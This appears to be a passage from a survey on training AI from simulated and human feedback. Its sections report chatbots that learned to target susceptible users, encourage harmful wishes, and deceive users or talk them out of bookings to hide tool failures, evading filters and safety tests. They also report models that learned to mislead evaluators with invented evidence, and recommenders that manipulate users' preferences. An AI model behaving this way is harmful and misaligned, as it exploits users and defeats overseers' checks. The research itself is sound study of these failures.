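A user simulator can take part in a whole conversation or browsing session, whereas a gold reward model only scores replies. Researchers can therefore use a simulator to train a policy on long interactions without real users, but the policy can exploit errors in the simulator's behaviour as well as in its scores.

### Testing a policy on a different simulator

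In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005) examined this problem in spoken dialogue systems, which take bookings by voice. They fitted three simulators to 697 recorded conversations between people and automated travel agents. The simplest, the bigram model, chooses the user's response based only on the system's last action, using the frequencies in the recordings. The Levin model adds some of the usual structure of a conversation, such as how likely a user is to supply a detail the system has asked for. The Pietquin model also tracks the user's goal.

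A policy was trained with Q-learning on each simulator to find out four details of a flight: the departure city, the destination, the date and the time. The policy could ask for details, confirm them with a direct question, or confirm them in passing by repeating them. In testing, a policy earned 25 points for each detail it obtained and 25 more for each one it confirmed, and lost a point for every action.

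At the time, researchers usually tested a policy on the simulator that had trained it. By that test, all three policies beat the hand-written systems. The bigram policy scored 129.9 on its own simulator, while the best hand-written system scored 108.2 with real users. But the bigram policy scored only 62.9 on the Pietquin simulator. The policies from the two better simulators scored about the same as the bigram policy on the bigram simulator.

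The bigram policy had adapted to a quirk of the bigram simulator. It often confirmed a detail in passing without asking anything else, and the bigram simulator replied anyway because it had not learned that people often say nothing to a confirmation on its own. The Pietquin simulator did not reply, so the conversation stalled.

The cross-test missed another fault because all the simulators shared it. Every learned policy opened by asking for all four details at once, whereas the hand-written systems asked for between 24 and 43 per cent of the missing details at a time. Real callers are more likely to be misheard or to hang up when asked several questions at once, but none of the simulators reproduced this. Schatzmann and colleagues suspected that some of the policies' high scores came from the simulators being too cooperative. Testing on a second simulator can therefore show that a policy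 is fitted to the peculiarities of the first, but not that it relies on an error both simulators share.

### Forecasting changes in users' tastes

In the ten-round news example, provoking users raised the recommender's reward when the simulator reproduced changes in their taste. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses such a simulator to forecast these changes before a recommender is deployed, and to train the recommender to avoid causing them.

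They represent a user's tastes at time t as a list of numbers uₜ and an item as a list of the same length, x. The item's value to the user is the product uₜ · x. Users usually pick items they value, with some randomness:

P(x | list, uₜ) ∝ (share of x in the list) · exp(β uₜ · x)

A larger β makes the choice more predictable. A neural network estimates the user's next tastes from their past lists and choices. Nobody records tastes directly, so training adjusts the network until this formula, applied to its estimates, gives the user's actual choices a high probability. To forecast the effect of a new policy, the simulation takes a list from the policy, draws a choice from the model, adds both to the user's history and repeats.

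Carroll and colleagues value the chosen items by the user's current tastes, by the user's initial tastes, and by the tastes the user would have developed under random recommendations, a change they call "natural". A policy that scores well only on current tastes has probably changed the user's tastes, so penalised training maximises the sum of all three values.

Checking the forecasts requires knowing the users' real tastes, so the "real" users in the experiment were also simulated. Their tastes drifted towards whatever was easier to satisfy, following a theory from economics. The researchers also made choices more predictable in some regions of taste, which created an incentive for a recommender to move users there. The learned model was trained on only 7,500 sequences of ten lists and choices. The table shows the true results of five policies.

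| Policy | Trained on | Value by current tastes | By initial tastes | By natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | True users | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | True users | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with penalty | True users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Long-term, no penalty | Learned model | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
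| Long-term, with penalty | Learned model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

Without a penalty, long-term optimisation gained the most engagement, but users ended up choosing items that were worthless by their initial tastes. The penalty removed most of this shift but reduced engagement by 30 per cent for policies trained on the true users and by 14 per cent for those trained on the learned model.

The learned model was more useful for training policies than for predicting their results. It predicted a sum of 7.17 for the unpenalised policy trained on it, more than twice the true 3.36. Its prediction for the penalised one, 15.15, was close to the true value. It therefore understated the harm most for the most harmful policy, although it still ranked both penalised policies above both unpenalised ones.

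Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real tastes change in more complicated ways than simulated ones, and that they chose a setting in which a long-term policy would act on its incentive to shift them. The penalty is deliberately cautious, so it applies even when a policy leads someone to a new interest they are glad to have.

### More clicks, fewer favourites

A recommender may get more clicks because it predicts its users' preferences better or because it exploits the way they choose. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) try to distinguish these two explanations in *Understanding or Manipulation*. Before any recommendations, they show each simulated user every item individually and record the probability of a click. They define the items with the highest probabilities as the user's favourites. They then train a recommender, let it interact with the same users, and measure the click rate and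 the share of clicks that go to favourites.

One example uses the decoy effect, in which an option looks better beside a similar but worse one. A traveller's favourite option is fast and expensive, another is slow and cheap, and a third, the decoy, is slightly slower and more expensive than the cheap one. Putting the cheap option and its decoy at the top of the list raises the click rate from 25.6 to 26.4 per cent but reduces the favourite's share of clicks from 50 to 24 per cent.

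Their Manipulation Score combines the two changes:

exp( max{(F₀ − F)/(F₀ + F), 0} + max{(C − C₀)/(C + C₀), 0} )

C is the list's click rate and F is the favourites' share of its clicks. C₀ and F₀ are the same quantities when the items appear in order of the user's initial preferences. A score of 1 means that, compared with that order, the list neither gains clicks nor reduces the favourites' share of them. For repeated recommendations, an additional measure, "preference shift", runs from 0, when the user's ranked list of favourites is unchanged, to 1, when it is completely different.

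The table compares simpler algorithms with ones that use more context. The users in the search and games settings are models fitted to real logs, and those in the topics setting follow invented rules.

| Setting | Algorithm | Click rate | Favourites' share of clicks | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | Scores each item alone | 20.1% | 74.7% | – |
| Search results | Considers the whole list | 20.3% | 72.9% | – |
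| Topics | Ignores recent clicks | 37.3% | 52.8% | 0.007 |
| Topics | Uses recent clicks | 38.3% | 32.0% | 0.014 |
| Online games | Ignores recent clicks | 46.4% | 69.7% | 0.758 |
| Online games | Uses recent clicks | 48.6% | 63.7% | 0.766 |

In every pair, the algorithm with more context got more clicks and sent a smaller share of them to favourites. The training data had a larger effect than the amount of context. At least half of the data came from policies designed to maximise clicks, and the algorithms copied what had worked for those policies. When most of the games data instead came from lists ranked by preference, the pattern reversed, and the algorithms that ignored recent clicks were more manipulative. A company that trains each recommender on its predecessor's log could unintentionally pass on manipulative behaviour.

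No real users took part in the experiments, so Zhu and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that real users can be heavily manipulated. The search simulator's predictions for items shown alone define the users' favourites, but these predictions may be poor because the simulator learned from pages of ten results. In the games setting, preference shift was already 0.65 when items appeared in order of preference, so most of the shift had little to do with the algorithm. A smaller share for old favourites could also mean that users had found something new they liked.

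### Chatbots trained for simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a chatbot would learn from thumbs-up feedback if some users approved of harmful replies. They started with Llama 3 8B, an openly available chatbot with safety training. Another language model, usually a second copy of Llama, played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. Training made the chatbot more likely to produce replies like the approved ones and less likely to produce replies like the disapproved ones. The updated chatbot then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising.

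They used ratings because language models proved very bad at following instructions to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally, as real users do.

The team tested four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings in all.

| Conversation | What earns a high rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the user and even give practical tips |
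| Booking | Apparent success, though the booking tool always fails and the user cannot see the error | To say the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something risky | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with even the most extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, the chatbot praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medicine from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets, and told her how to avoid being noticed. The same kinds of behaviour emerged in three sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

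These results assume that every user rewards such replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy test with a mixture of users. Most gave good ratings only to sound advice, but a susceptible minority rewarded encouragement of their harmful wishes. The chatbot received a short profile of each user, which described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on it and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, it learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This policy earns the highest reward because it gets good ratings from both groups.

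The chatbot learned to target susceptible users even when their profiles did not mention gullibility. In further tests with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the profiles differed only in whether the user preferred red or blue, and the chatbot learned to use that difference. When the profiles and opening messages were identical, it had to work out the user's type during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of those conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with other users.

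### Why filters and safety tests failed

To reduce the harmful behaviour, the team mixed standard safety data into the training examples. This had little effect, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the examples. They also had another model, GPT-4o mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked reliably.

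In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most harmful examples, yet the chatbot still learned to produce replies that the filter would have rejected. Borderline replies remained in the data. If the more indulgent ones got higher ratings, training may have made the chatbot more indulgent than any example it had seen.

In the booking conversations, the filter let subtler deception through, even though it had access to the tool's errors and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. Filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that bookings had succeeded. Instead, the chatbot learned to make users doubt whether they wanted to book, for instance by bringing up the weather at their destination. Users would eventually discover a missing booking, but they might never realise that the chatbot had talked them out of a trip because its tool was broken.

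Standard safety tests missed much of this. Training often left the chatbot's scores unchanged on two tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original. The tests probably missed the behaviour because their questions contain nothing to suggest that a user is susceptible. Adding safety data improved the scores even though the therapy chatbot remained harmful, so a developer relying on the scores would have wrongly concluded that the added data had solved the problem.

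Asking the trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning didn't prevent the harm either. It almost always argued that its encouragement was good for the user, sometimes by misreading the facts it had been given. Its training had never included written reasoning.

### The objection that the users were simulated

The obvious objection is that all of this feedback was simulated. Williams and colleagues concede that some details are unrealistic, since booking tools always fail in the simulations and risky behaviour reliably leads to good experiences and higher ratings. They reply that they wanted to show that harmful behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. It emerged even when only 2 per cent of simulated users rewarded it, so the result matters if a small minority of real users would do the same. They find this plausible because people like to be agreed with, often judge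 a reply before its consequences appear, and can't see everything a chatbot does. An experiment with real users would have been expensive and, with topics such as addiction, possibly unethical. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found similar effects with human annotators in less serious situations.

This is a good answer to the objection that most users are not like the simulated ones, but a weaker answer to the objection that real feedback would be less clear and consistent. The simulated minority reliably rewarded encouragement, and in most tests the chatbot could recognise them from a profile or their first message. Real users rarely rate anything, and their ratings are noisy, so the pattern would be harder to learn from the same number of conversations. But a large service would have far more conversations to learn from, and the experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger.

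The harm in the experiment comes from signal error. The simulated ratings count as the users' true reactions, and the chatbot gets high ratings in ways that harm the users. Williams and colleagues did not measure model error, which is how far the simulated reactions differ from those of real people.

Other experiments rewarded conversations of up to ten steps. In theory, longer conversations give a policy more opportunity to gain from influencing the user, but training became unstable, and harmful behaviour was no more common than with one or two steps.

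### Assistants trained on simulated conversations

Other researchers use simulated users to make assistants more helpful. Rewarding a chatbot only for its next reply does little to encourage clarifying questions, because their benefit comes later. *CollabLLM* (2025) instead simulates how the conversation would continue after each candidate reply and rewards the reply for its estimated contribution to the whole conversation. On three tasks, including writing a document, its task performance was on average 18.5 per cent higher than that of the comparison systems, and language-model judges rated its interactivity 46.3 per cent higher.

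The simulated user in this kind of work is usually an ordinary assistant told to act like a person. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a poor choice, because developers train assistants to be clear, thorough and cooperative, and users often are not. At Microsoft, the researchers trained a "user language model", UserLM, on the human side of about 344,000 conversations with ChatGPT. Given a short summary of what the person wanted and the conversation so far, it learned to write the person's next message or end the conversation. The summary deliberately left out details, because the model would have merely repeated a complete description.

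*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts real users' words. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely word fragments. On new conversations, UserLM with 8 billion parameters had a perplexity of 4.3. A Llama assistant of the same size, prompted to act as the user, had 21.4, and a smaller one did better, at 16.1. UserLM also varied its opening messages about as much as people do.

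GPT-4o succeeded at mathematics and coding problems 74.6 per cent of the time when a prompted assistant played the user, and 57.4 per cent of the time when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. However, a simulator that explained the problems less clearly than real people do would also lower the success rate, so the lower figure alone does not show that UserLM is more realistic.

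### Do the gains carry over to people?

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested user simulators by evaluating the assistants trained with them. They trained copies of a small, 3-billion-parameter assistant in simulated conversations of up to five turns. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages. They kept everything else the same, including the two language-model judges whose scores for each conversation served as the reward.

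They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. At each turn, participants saw replies from two assistants and chose the one they preferred.

| Assistant | Judges' score with the prompted simulator | Judges' score with the fine-tuned simulator | Share of human choices won against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the prompted simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
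| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the prompted simulator raised the assistant's score by 20 points when it talked to that simulator and by 12 when it talked to the other one, but people noticed no improvement. As with the booking systems of 2005, testing on a different simulator revealed part of the problem, but here it still suggested a large gain. The simulated and human results are not exactly comparable, since the simulated conversations covered many subjects and the human study covered only writing.

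According to Suh and colleagues, earlier projects such as *CollabLLM* and the training system UserRL evaluated assistants with the same kind of role-playing simulator used to train them. Schatzmann and colleagues had warned against this practice. But *CollabLLM* also included a study with people, and Suh and colleagues followed that study's protocol.

More realistic prompts helped somewhat. Language-model judges compared each trained assistant with the original on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. The assistant trained with the basic prompted simulator won 55 per cent of comparisons. Starting each simulated conversation with a real user's message raised this to 60 per cent, and adding personalities, such as an impatient user, raised it to 61. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 68 per cent. Replacing the prompted model with a newer and larger one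 made no significant difference, but enlarging the fine-tuned simulator to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate to 75 per cent. A more capable model apparently writes more fluent messages but does not behave more like a user unless it also learns from real users.

The fine-tuned simulator's advantage was greatest for creative writing and role-play. Suh and colleagues found no significant difference for mathematics and coding, where tasks usually have a correct answer and so the result depends less on how the assistant handles the user. They also warn that a simulator must stay realistic as the assistant changes. They trained theirs on conversations with chatbots from 2023 and 2024, and people may respond differently to a better chatbot. The assistant trained with it still performed best when a second simulator, fitted to later conversations, played the user.

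### How simulated users differ from real ones

Despite the popularity of simulated users, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that direct comparisons with people were still scarce. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, carried out a large one. They used τ-bench, a test in which a customer asks an AI agent to change a flight or return a purchase. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the same role in 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators while keeping the agent the same. GPT-4o, a widely used simulator, differed from people in these ways:

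| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once, whereas a person might say only that they needed help with a return. When the agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain, while simulators politely tried something else. These differences make the agent's job easier. It completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators, and most of the general-purpose simulators produced a higher success rate than people.

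Zhou and colleagues combine the differences into an index from 0 to 100. For each kind of behaviour, they divide twice the smaller rate by the sum of the two rates. The rates for politeness in the table, for example, give 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or 48 per cent agreement. The index averages the agreement on four groups of such behaviours, on task success and on ratings. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

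UserLM scored 62.0, below most of the general-purpose models. It sometimes forgot its role and introduced itself as a customer service agent, and its messages contained nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details as people's. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM than with real people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to UserLM's difficulty in following complicated instructions, not to realism. Some of the drop that Naous and colleagues observed with GPT-4o may have the same cause. Training on real messages worked well for Suh and colleagues, but their simulator played the kind of user it had learned from. UserLM had learned from general conversations with ChatGPT but had to play a customer with an assigned problem.

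Simulators also rated the agent differently from people. GPT-5.1 rated its human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale with a range of 2, and gave much higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. Its ratings of task completion were slightly lower. A policy trained on such ratings would be rewarded too much for the experience it gives users.

τ-bench uses an automatic check instead of a rating. The check compares the final state of the company's database with the expected one, and it also agreed poorly with people. They considered the agent successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those that passed. Later audits found errors in the benchmark's tasks and checks, which may explain some of the disagreement.

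Correcting a simulator with instructions proved difficult. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5 mini based on the differences they had found. In a test on 50 tasks, some behaviours moved closer to those of people, but others moved further away, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The participants in Zhou and colleagues' study were also playing a part. Someone paid to return an imaginary purchase may be more patient than a customer who wants their money back, in which case the gap between simulated and real users would be wider than the study found. Most participants were English speakers in the United States, and the word lists used to detect politeness or anger are crude. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to check whether the ranking of agents holds. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, avoids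 the problem in part of its training by learning from its users' reactions.

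## Studies with human participants

Recruited participants give their own reactions, but to tasks that researchers have chosen. The researchers therefore often know the correct answer and can measure errors in the feedback, which a company can rarely do with its own users. Researchers can also check whether people react as a model predicted.

### Learning from a human trainer

In one kind of study, a person watches a robot or a game character and signals whether its last action was good or bad. TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, uses these signals to train a model of the trainer. The model H(s, a) predicts the feedback that the trainer would give to action *a* in state *s*. As Karalus and Lindner (2021) explain in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, the learner updates H with each new signal and then takes the action with the highest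 predicted feedback. In the simplest form, a signal f changes the prediction by

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + η · [f − H(s, a)]

where η, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the step. The method involves no planning, on the assumption that trainers already take an action's later consequences into account when they judge it.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) has no model of the trainer. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, apply each signal directly to the policy:

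Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is the learning rate, and the ∇ log π term is the same as in decoupled approval. A positive signal makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and silence leaves the policy unchanged.

The rule comes from actor-critic methods, in which a "critic" estimates how good each action was and the policy, or "actor", changes accordingly. In COACH the trainer takes the critic's place. The signal then has to estimate the action's *advantage*:

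A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected from taking action *a* now and following the current policy afterwards. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy might take. The advantage is therefore how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues show that if trainers' signals equal the advantage, learning converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

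TAMER acts on modelled feedback, while COACH learns from observed feedback. TAMER's fitted model can guide the learner in situations that the trainer never judged, or after the trainer has stopped giving feedback, whereas COACH needs feedback from the trainer for every change in its behaviour.

### Feedback that depends on the learner's progress

A model of the trainer is only useful if the trainer would judge the same action in the same way next time. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with online participants, who were asked to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided the green squares. After every step, participants rated the dog on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (lavish praise). The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. On its first two walks, it crossed the green squares, made a needless detour around them, or took the best route,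 depending on the participant's group. On the third walk, every dog made the detour. The table shows how participants judged the first step of that walk.

| Route on the first two walks | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Across the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| The detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| The best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People whose dog had behaved badly praised the same step that everyone else punished. The advantage partly explains this. Suppose that crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour then has an advantage of 6 for a dog that usually crosses the green squares, −4 for one that usually takes the best route, and 0 for one that always takes the detour. Yet participants whose dog always took the detour gave clearly negative feedback, perhaps because they had lost patience with a dog that ignored two rounds of correction. The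 experiment is good evidence that people judge an action against the learner's past behaviour, but weaker evidence that their judgements match the advantage.

Such feedback causes model error that more data won't remove. H has a single value for each state and action, so if the detour gets 6 early in training and −4 later, a model fitted to equal numbers of both predicts 1, which is wrong at both stages. Praise for a good action also tends to fade once the learner has adopted it. The advantage fades too, since an action that the policy always takes is no better than its usual behaviour. A model fitted to this fading praise will assign the action a lower value, as if it had become worse.

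MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They used TAMER to train it to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They rewarded staying with many rapid button presses, which added up to a large signal. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, and they pressed the button once. The robot then drove forward. To see why, suppose H was 5 for staying and 4 for driving forward. With η = 0.5, a reward of 1 lowers the prediction for staying from 5 to 3, which is below the 4 for driving forward. Under COACH, by contrast, any positive signal makes staying more likely.

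They also taught the robot five behaviours, such as following a ball. COACH learned each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three of the five and often needed reminders. This comparison is less convincing than the one with the virtual dog because the only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately reduced praise for behaviours the robot had mastered, a habit that suits COACH. In 2021, Karalus and Lindner still regarded it as an open question which assumption about feedback people prefer.

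In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH could behave sub-optimally under all three kinds of feedback they analysed, including advantage. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges under each of them.

Fitted models remain attractive because trainers' time is scarce. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) ask the trainer how to improve an action, for example "more to the left", and train a neural network φ to predict the correction. The robot can then correct an action several times without asking again:

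aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + φ(s, aₖ)

Each correction moves the action further from those that the trainer judged, so the predictions become less reliable. Schiavi and colleagues therefore collect new feedback on the corrected actions and retrain the network, which resembles iterated RLHF. They can also limit how far an action may move from the original, much as the KL penalty does. In a simulated billiards game, 500 to 1,000 judgements reduced the training needed by about a third. However, another algorithm supplied those judgements, and a person gave feedback only in the final test, with a real walking robot. An algorithm doesn't become stricter as the learner improves, so the billiards result is weak evidence about whether the network could cope with a trainer who does.

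### A telephone system trained by its callers

In the 2000s, researchers usually trained spoken dialogue systems with simulated users, because conventional reinforcement learning needed around 100,000 conversations. *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, 2011) describes a system trained with human callers instead. The system gave them information by telephone about some 400 restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge. It began with a random policy and learned after every call.

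To learn from so few calls, the team used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns similar values to similar situations, so each call provides information about many situations. The model also estimates its own uncertainty, which let the system choose actions by Thompson sampling. As a result, it seldom repeated actions already found to be bad.

The callers were paid participants with assigned tasks, such as finding a pub that allows children and has a television, and getting its address, telephone number and postcode. At the end of the call they pressed 1 if they thought they had succeeded and 0 if not. A successful call earned 20 points, minus one for each turn it took. After 680 calls, the callers' success ratings for the new policy were statistically indistinguishable from those for a policy trained on a simulator that had taken several person-years to build. The new policy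 may have been no better because the simulator closely matched real users, as Gašić and colleagues suggest.

They then let the system keep learning until 252 people had made 2,960 calls. Performance rose and fell slowly instead of settling at a maximum, and from around call 1,500 the ratings no longer followed the task completion rate. The researchers knew what each caller had been told to find out, so they could compare ratings with task completion directly.

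| Policy | Calls rated successful | Calls fully completed | Completed calls rated successful | Incomplete calls rated successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.3% | 17.7% | 80% | 26% |
| Learning from callers | 76.9% | 53.8% | 94% | 57% |
| Trained on the simulator | 85.7% | 63.7% | 94% | 68% |

Callers noticed most of the random policy's failures but fewer than half of the trained policies' failures. Gašić and colleagues think that people easily spot a failure when a system behaves irrationally but tend to assume success when it behaves sensibly. The trained policies' failures may also have been less serious. A trained system might have found the right pub and left out only the postcode, sometimes because the caller forgot to ask for it. Zhou and colleagues' participants disagreed with an automatic check in a similar way.

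The reward therefore becomes less informative about task completion as the policy improves. Before turns were subtracted, a completed call with the random policy earned on average 20 × (0.80 − 0.26) = 10.8 points more than an incomplete one. The difference was 7.4 points for the policy learning from callers and 5.2 for the one trained on the simulator.

In a separate simulation, the system performed fairly well despite misunderstood speech, but inaccurate rewards 30 per cent of the time harmed its performance much more. The team therefore tried removing unreliable ratings. The caller's rating agreed with full completion in 1,362 of 1,952 recorded calls. A policy trained only on those 1,362 calls succeeded more often than one trained on all 1,952.

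This filtering modifies feedback by deleting some of it, and it worked because the researchers knew every caller's task. A company whose callers choose their own tasks has no record of what those tasks are. The researchers compared the two policies on simulated users, so the gain from filtering still had to be confirmed with people. For real services, they suggested using less direct evidence of success, such as whether the caller goes on to make a reservation.

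### Tutors tested on models of students

Designers of tutoring systems want the system to choose the exercises that help students learn the most, but a test score arrives only at the end of the course. They therefore often build a student model, which predicts how each exercise will change what a student knows. They then look for the teaching policy that works best with simulated students.

Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill tested teaching policies in a computer tutor that taught fractions to American fourth and fifth graders. They gathered data from over 1,000 pupils, then assigned each of more than 300 others to one of five policies. The final test scores showed no significant differences. One fault in the predictions was that they assumed every pupil would do 40 problems. Pupils with the simple baseline policy did about 48 on average, because it set a type of problem that was quick to do,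 while those with the other policies averaged 28 or fewer. The extra practice may have made up for the lack of variety in the baseline pupils' lessons.

The team's response was the method in *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017), which tests each policy on several student models, including ones that played no part in its design. An invented example shows the idea, with predicted scores out of 16:

| Policy | Student model 1 | Student model 2 | Student model 3 |
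|---|---|---|---|
| Current lessons | 8.0 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Policy A, designed with model 1 | 10.4 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| Policy B | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.9 |

A designer who used only the first model would choose policy A, although policy A does worse than the current lessons under the other two models. Policy B has a smaller predicted gain, but that gain does not depend on a single model of how students learn.

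Doroudi and colleagues then used the method to choose a policy for a second experiment. The chosen policy set the quickest problems first and skipped any whose skills the pupil had probably mastered. Several models, fitted to different sets of pupils, predicted that it would raise test scores by between 0.31 and 2.23 points out of 16, and most predicted at least one point. In the experiment, which had 220 pupils, the average score was 7.97 with the new policy and 8.12 with the baseline. Pupils given the new policy improved slightly more from the pre-test, by 1.55 points compared with 1.32, but this difference was not significant.

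All the models estimated the time for each problem from earlier pupils' times. This was a mistake, because most of those pupils had practised a lot before reaching the quick problems, and pupils who met the same problems at the start took much longer. The new pupils also differed from the earlier ones, and when the researchers later analysed one school district separately, the predicted advantage was much smaller. Testing on several student models therefore has the same weakness as testing a dialogue policy on a second simulator.

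Importance weighting avoids student models by reweighting the results of real students. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues used an unbiased estimate of this kind to choose policies for a mathematics game, then tested the best ones on 2,000 students. The adaptive policy raised the reward by 32 per cent compared with random and expert-designed sequences. However, the reward measured progress through the game, so students may have completed more levels without learning more.

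This approach would not have worked for the fractions tutor, which chose among 155 activities. If earlier pupils had received activities at random, any particular sequence of three would have occurred about once in 3.7 million pupils, and a course contains dozens of activities. A system can instead learn while it teaches, as Gašić and colleagues' system learned while talking to callers. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* (2020) describes a system that assigns activities to online learners without any existing course data. It compared favourably with two other ways of assigning activities on learning, dropout and the number of assignments considered together.

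### Training for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training language models on predicted approval makes their answers more correct or only more convincing. It used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in a set of about 34.

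The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the team trained them with ordinary reinforcement learning. For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments in that task and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two chatbots. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the team simulated them. Programmers in a pilot study checked a program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests in the full set. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between evaluators and higher than the 0.49 for true correctness.

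Then thirty-five people experienced in reading and answering questions had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten student programmers had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether the output came from before or after training, and they earned more money for correct verdicts. Each task used 250 questions. The table's last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

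| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. Their error rate rose by 15.6 points but approval rose by only 6.0, so they must also have rejected more correct answers than before.

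The evaluators used the full three minutes for reading answers both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness does not explain the result. A few gullible people did not produce it either, since the error rate rose for 71 to 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the task and reward. The evidence is weaker for programming, where there were only ten evaluators and the rise in errors was barely significant (p = 0.049).

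The trained models' wrong answers were harder to recognise. Before training, a model might argue for one option and end up defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more plausible. The trained models' programs were more tangled, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the trained model's program passed 32.6 per cent of the full tests and the untrained model's passed 58.1 per cent. The evaluator found the mistake in the untrained model's program because its structure was clear, but accepted the trained model's program after it passed all three of the evaluator's own tests.

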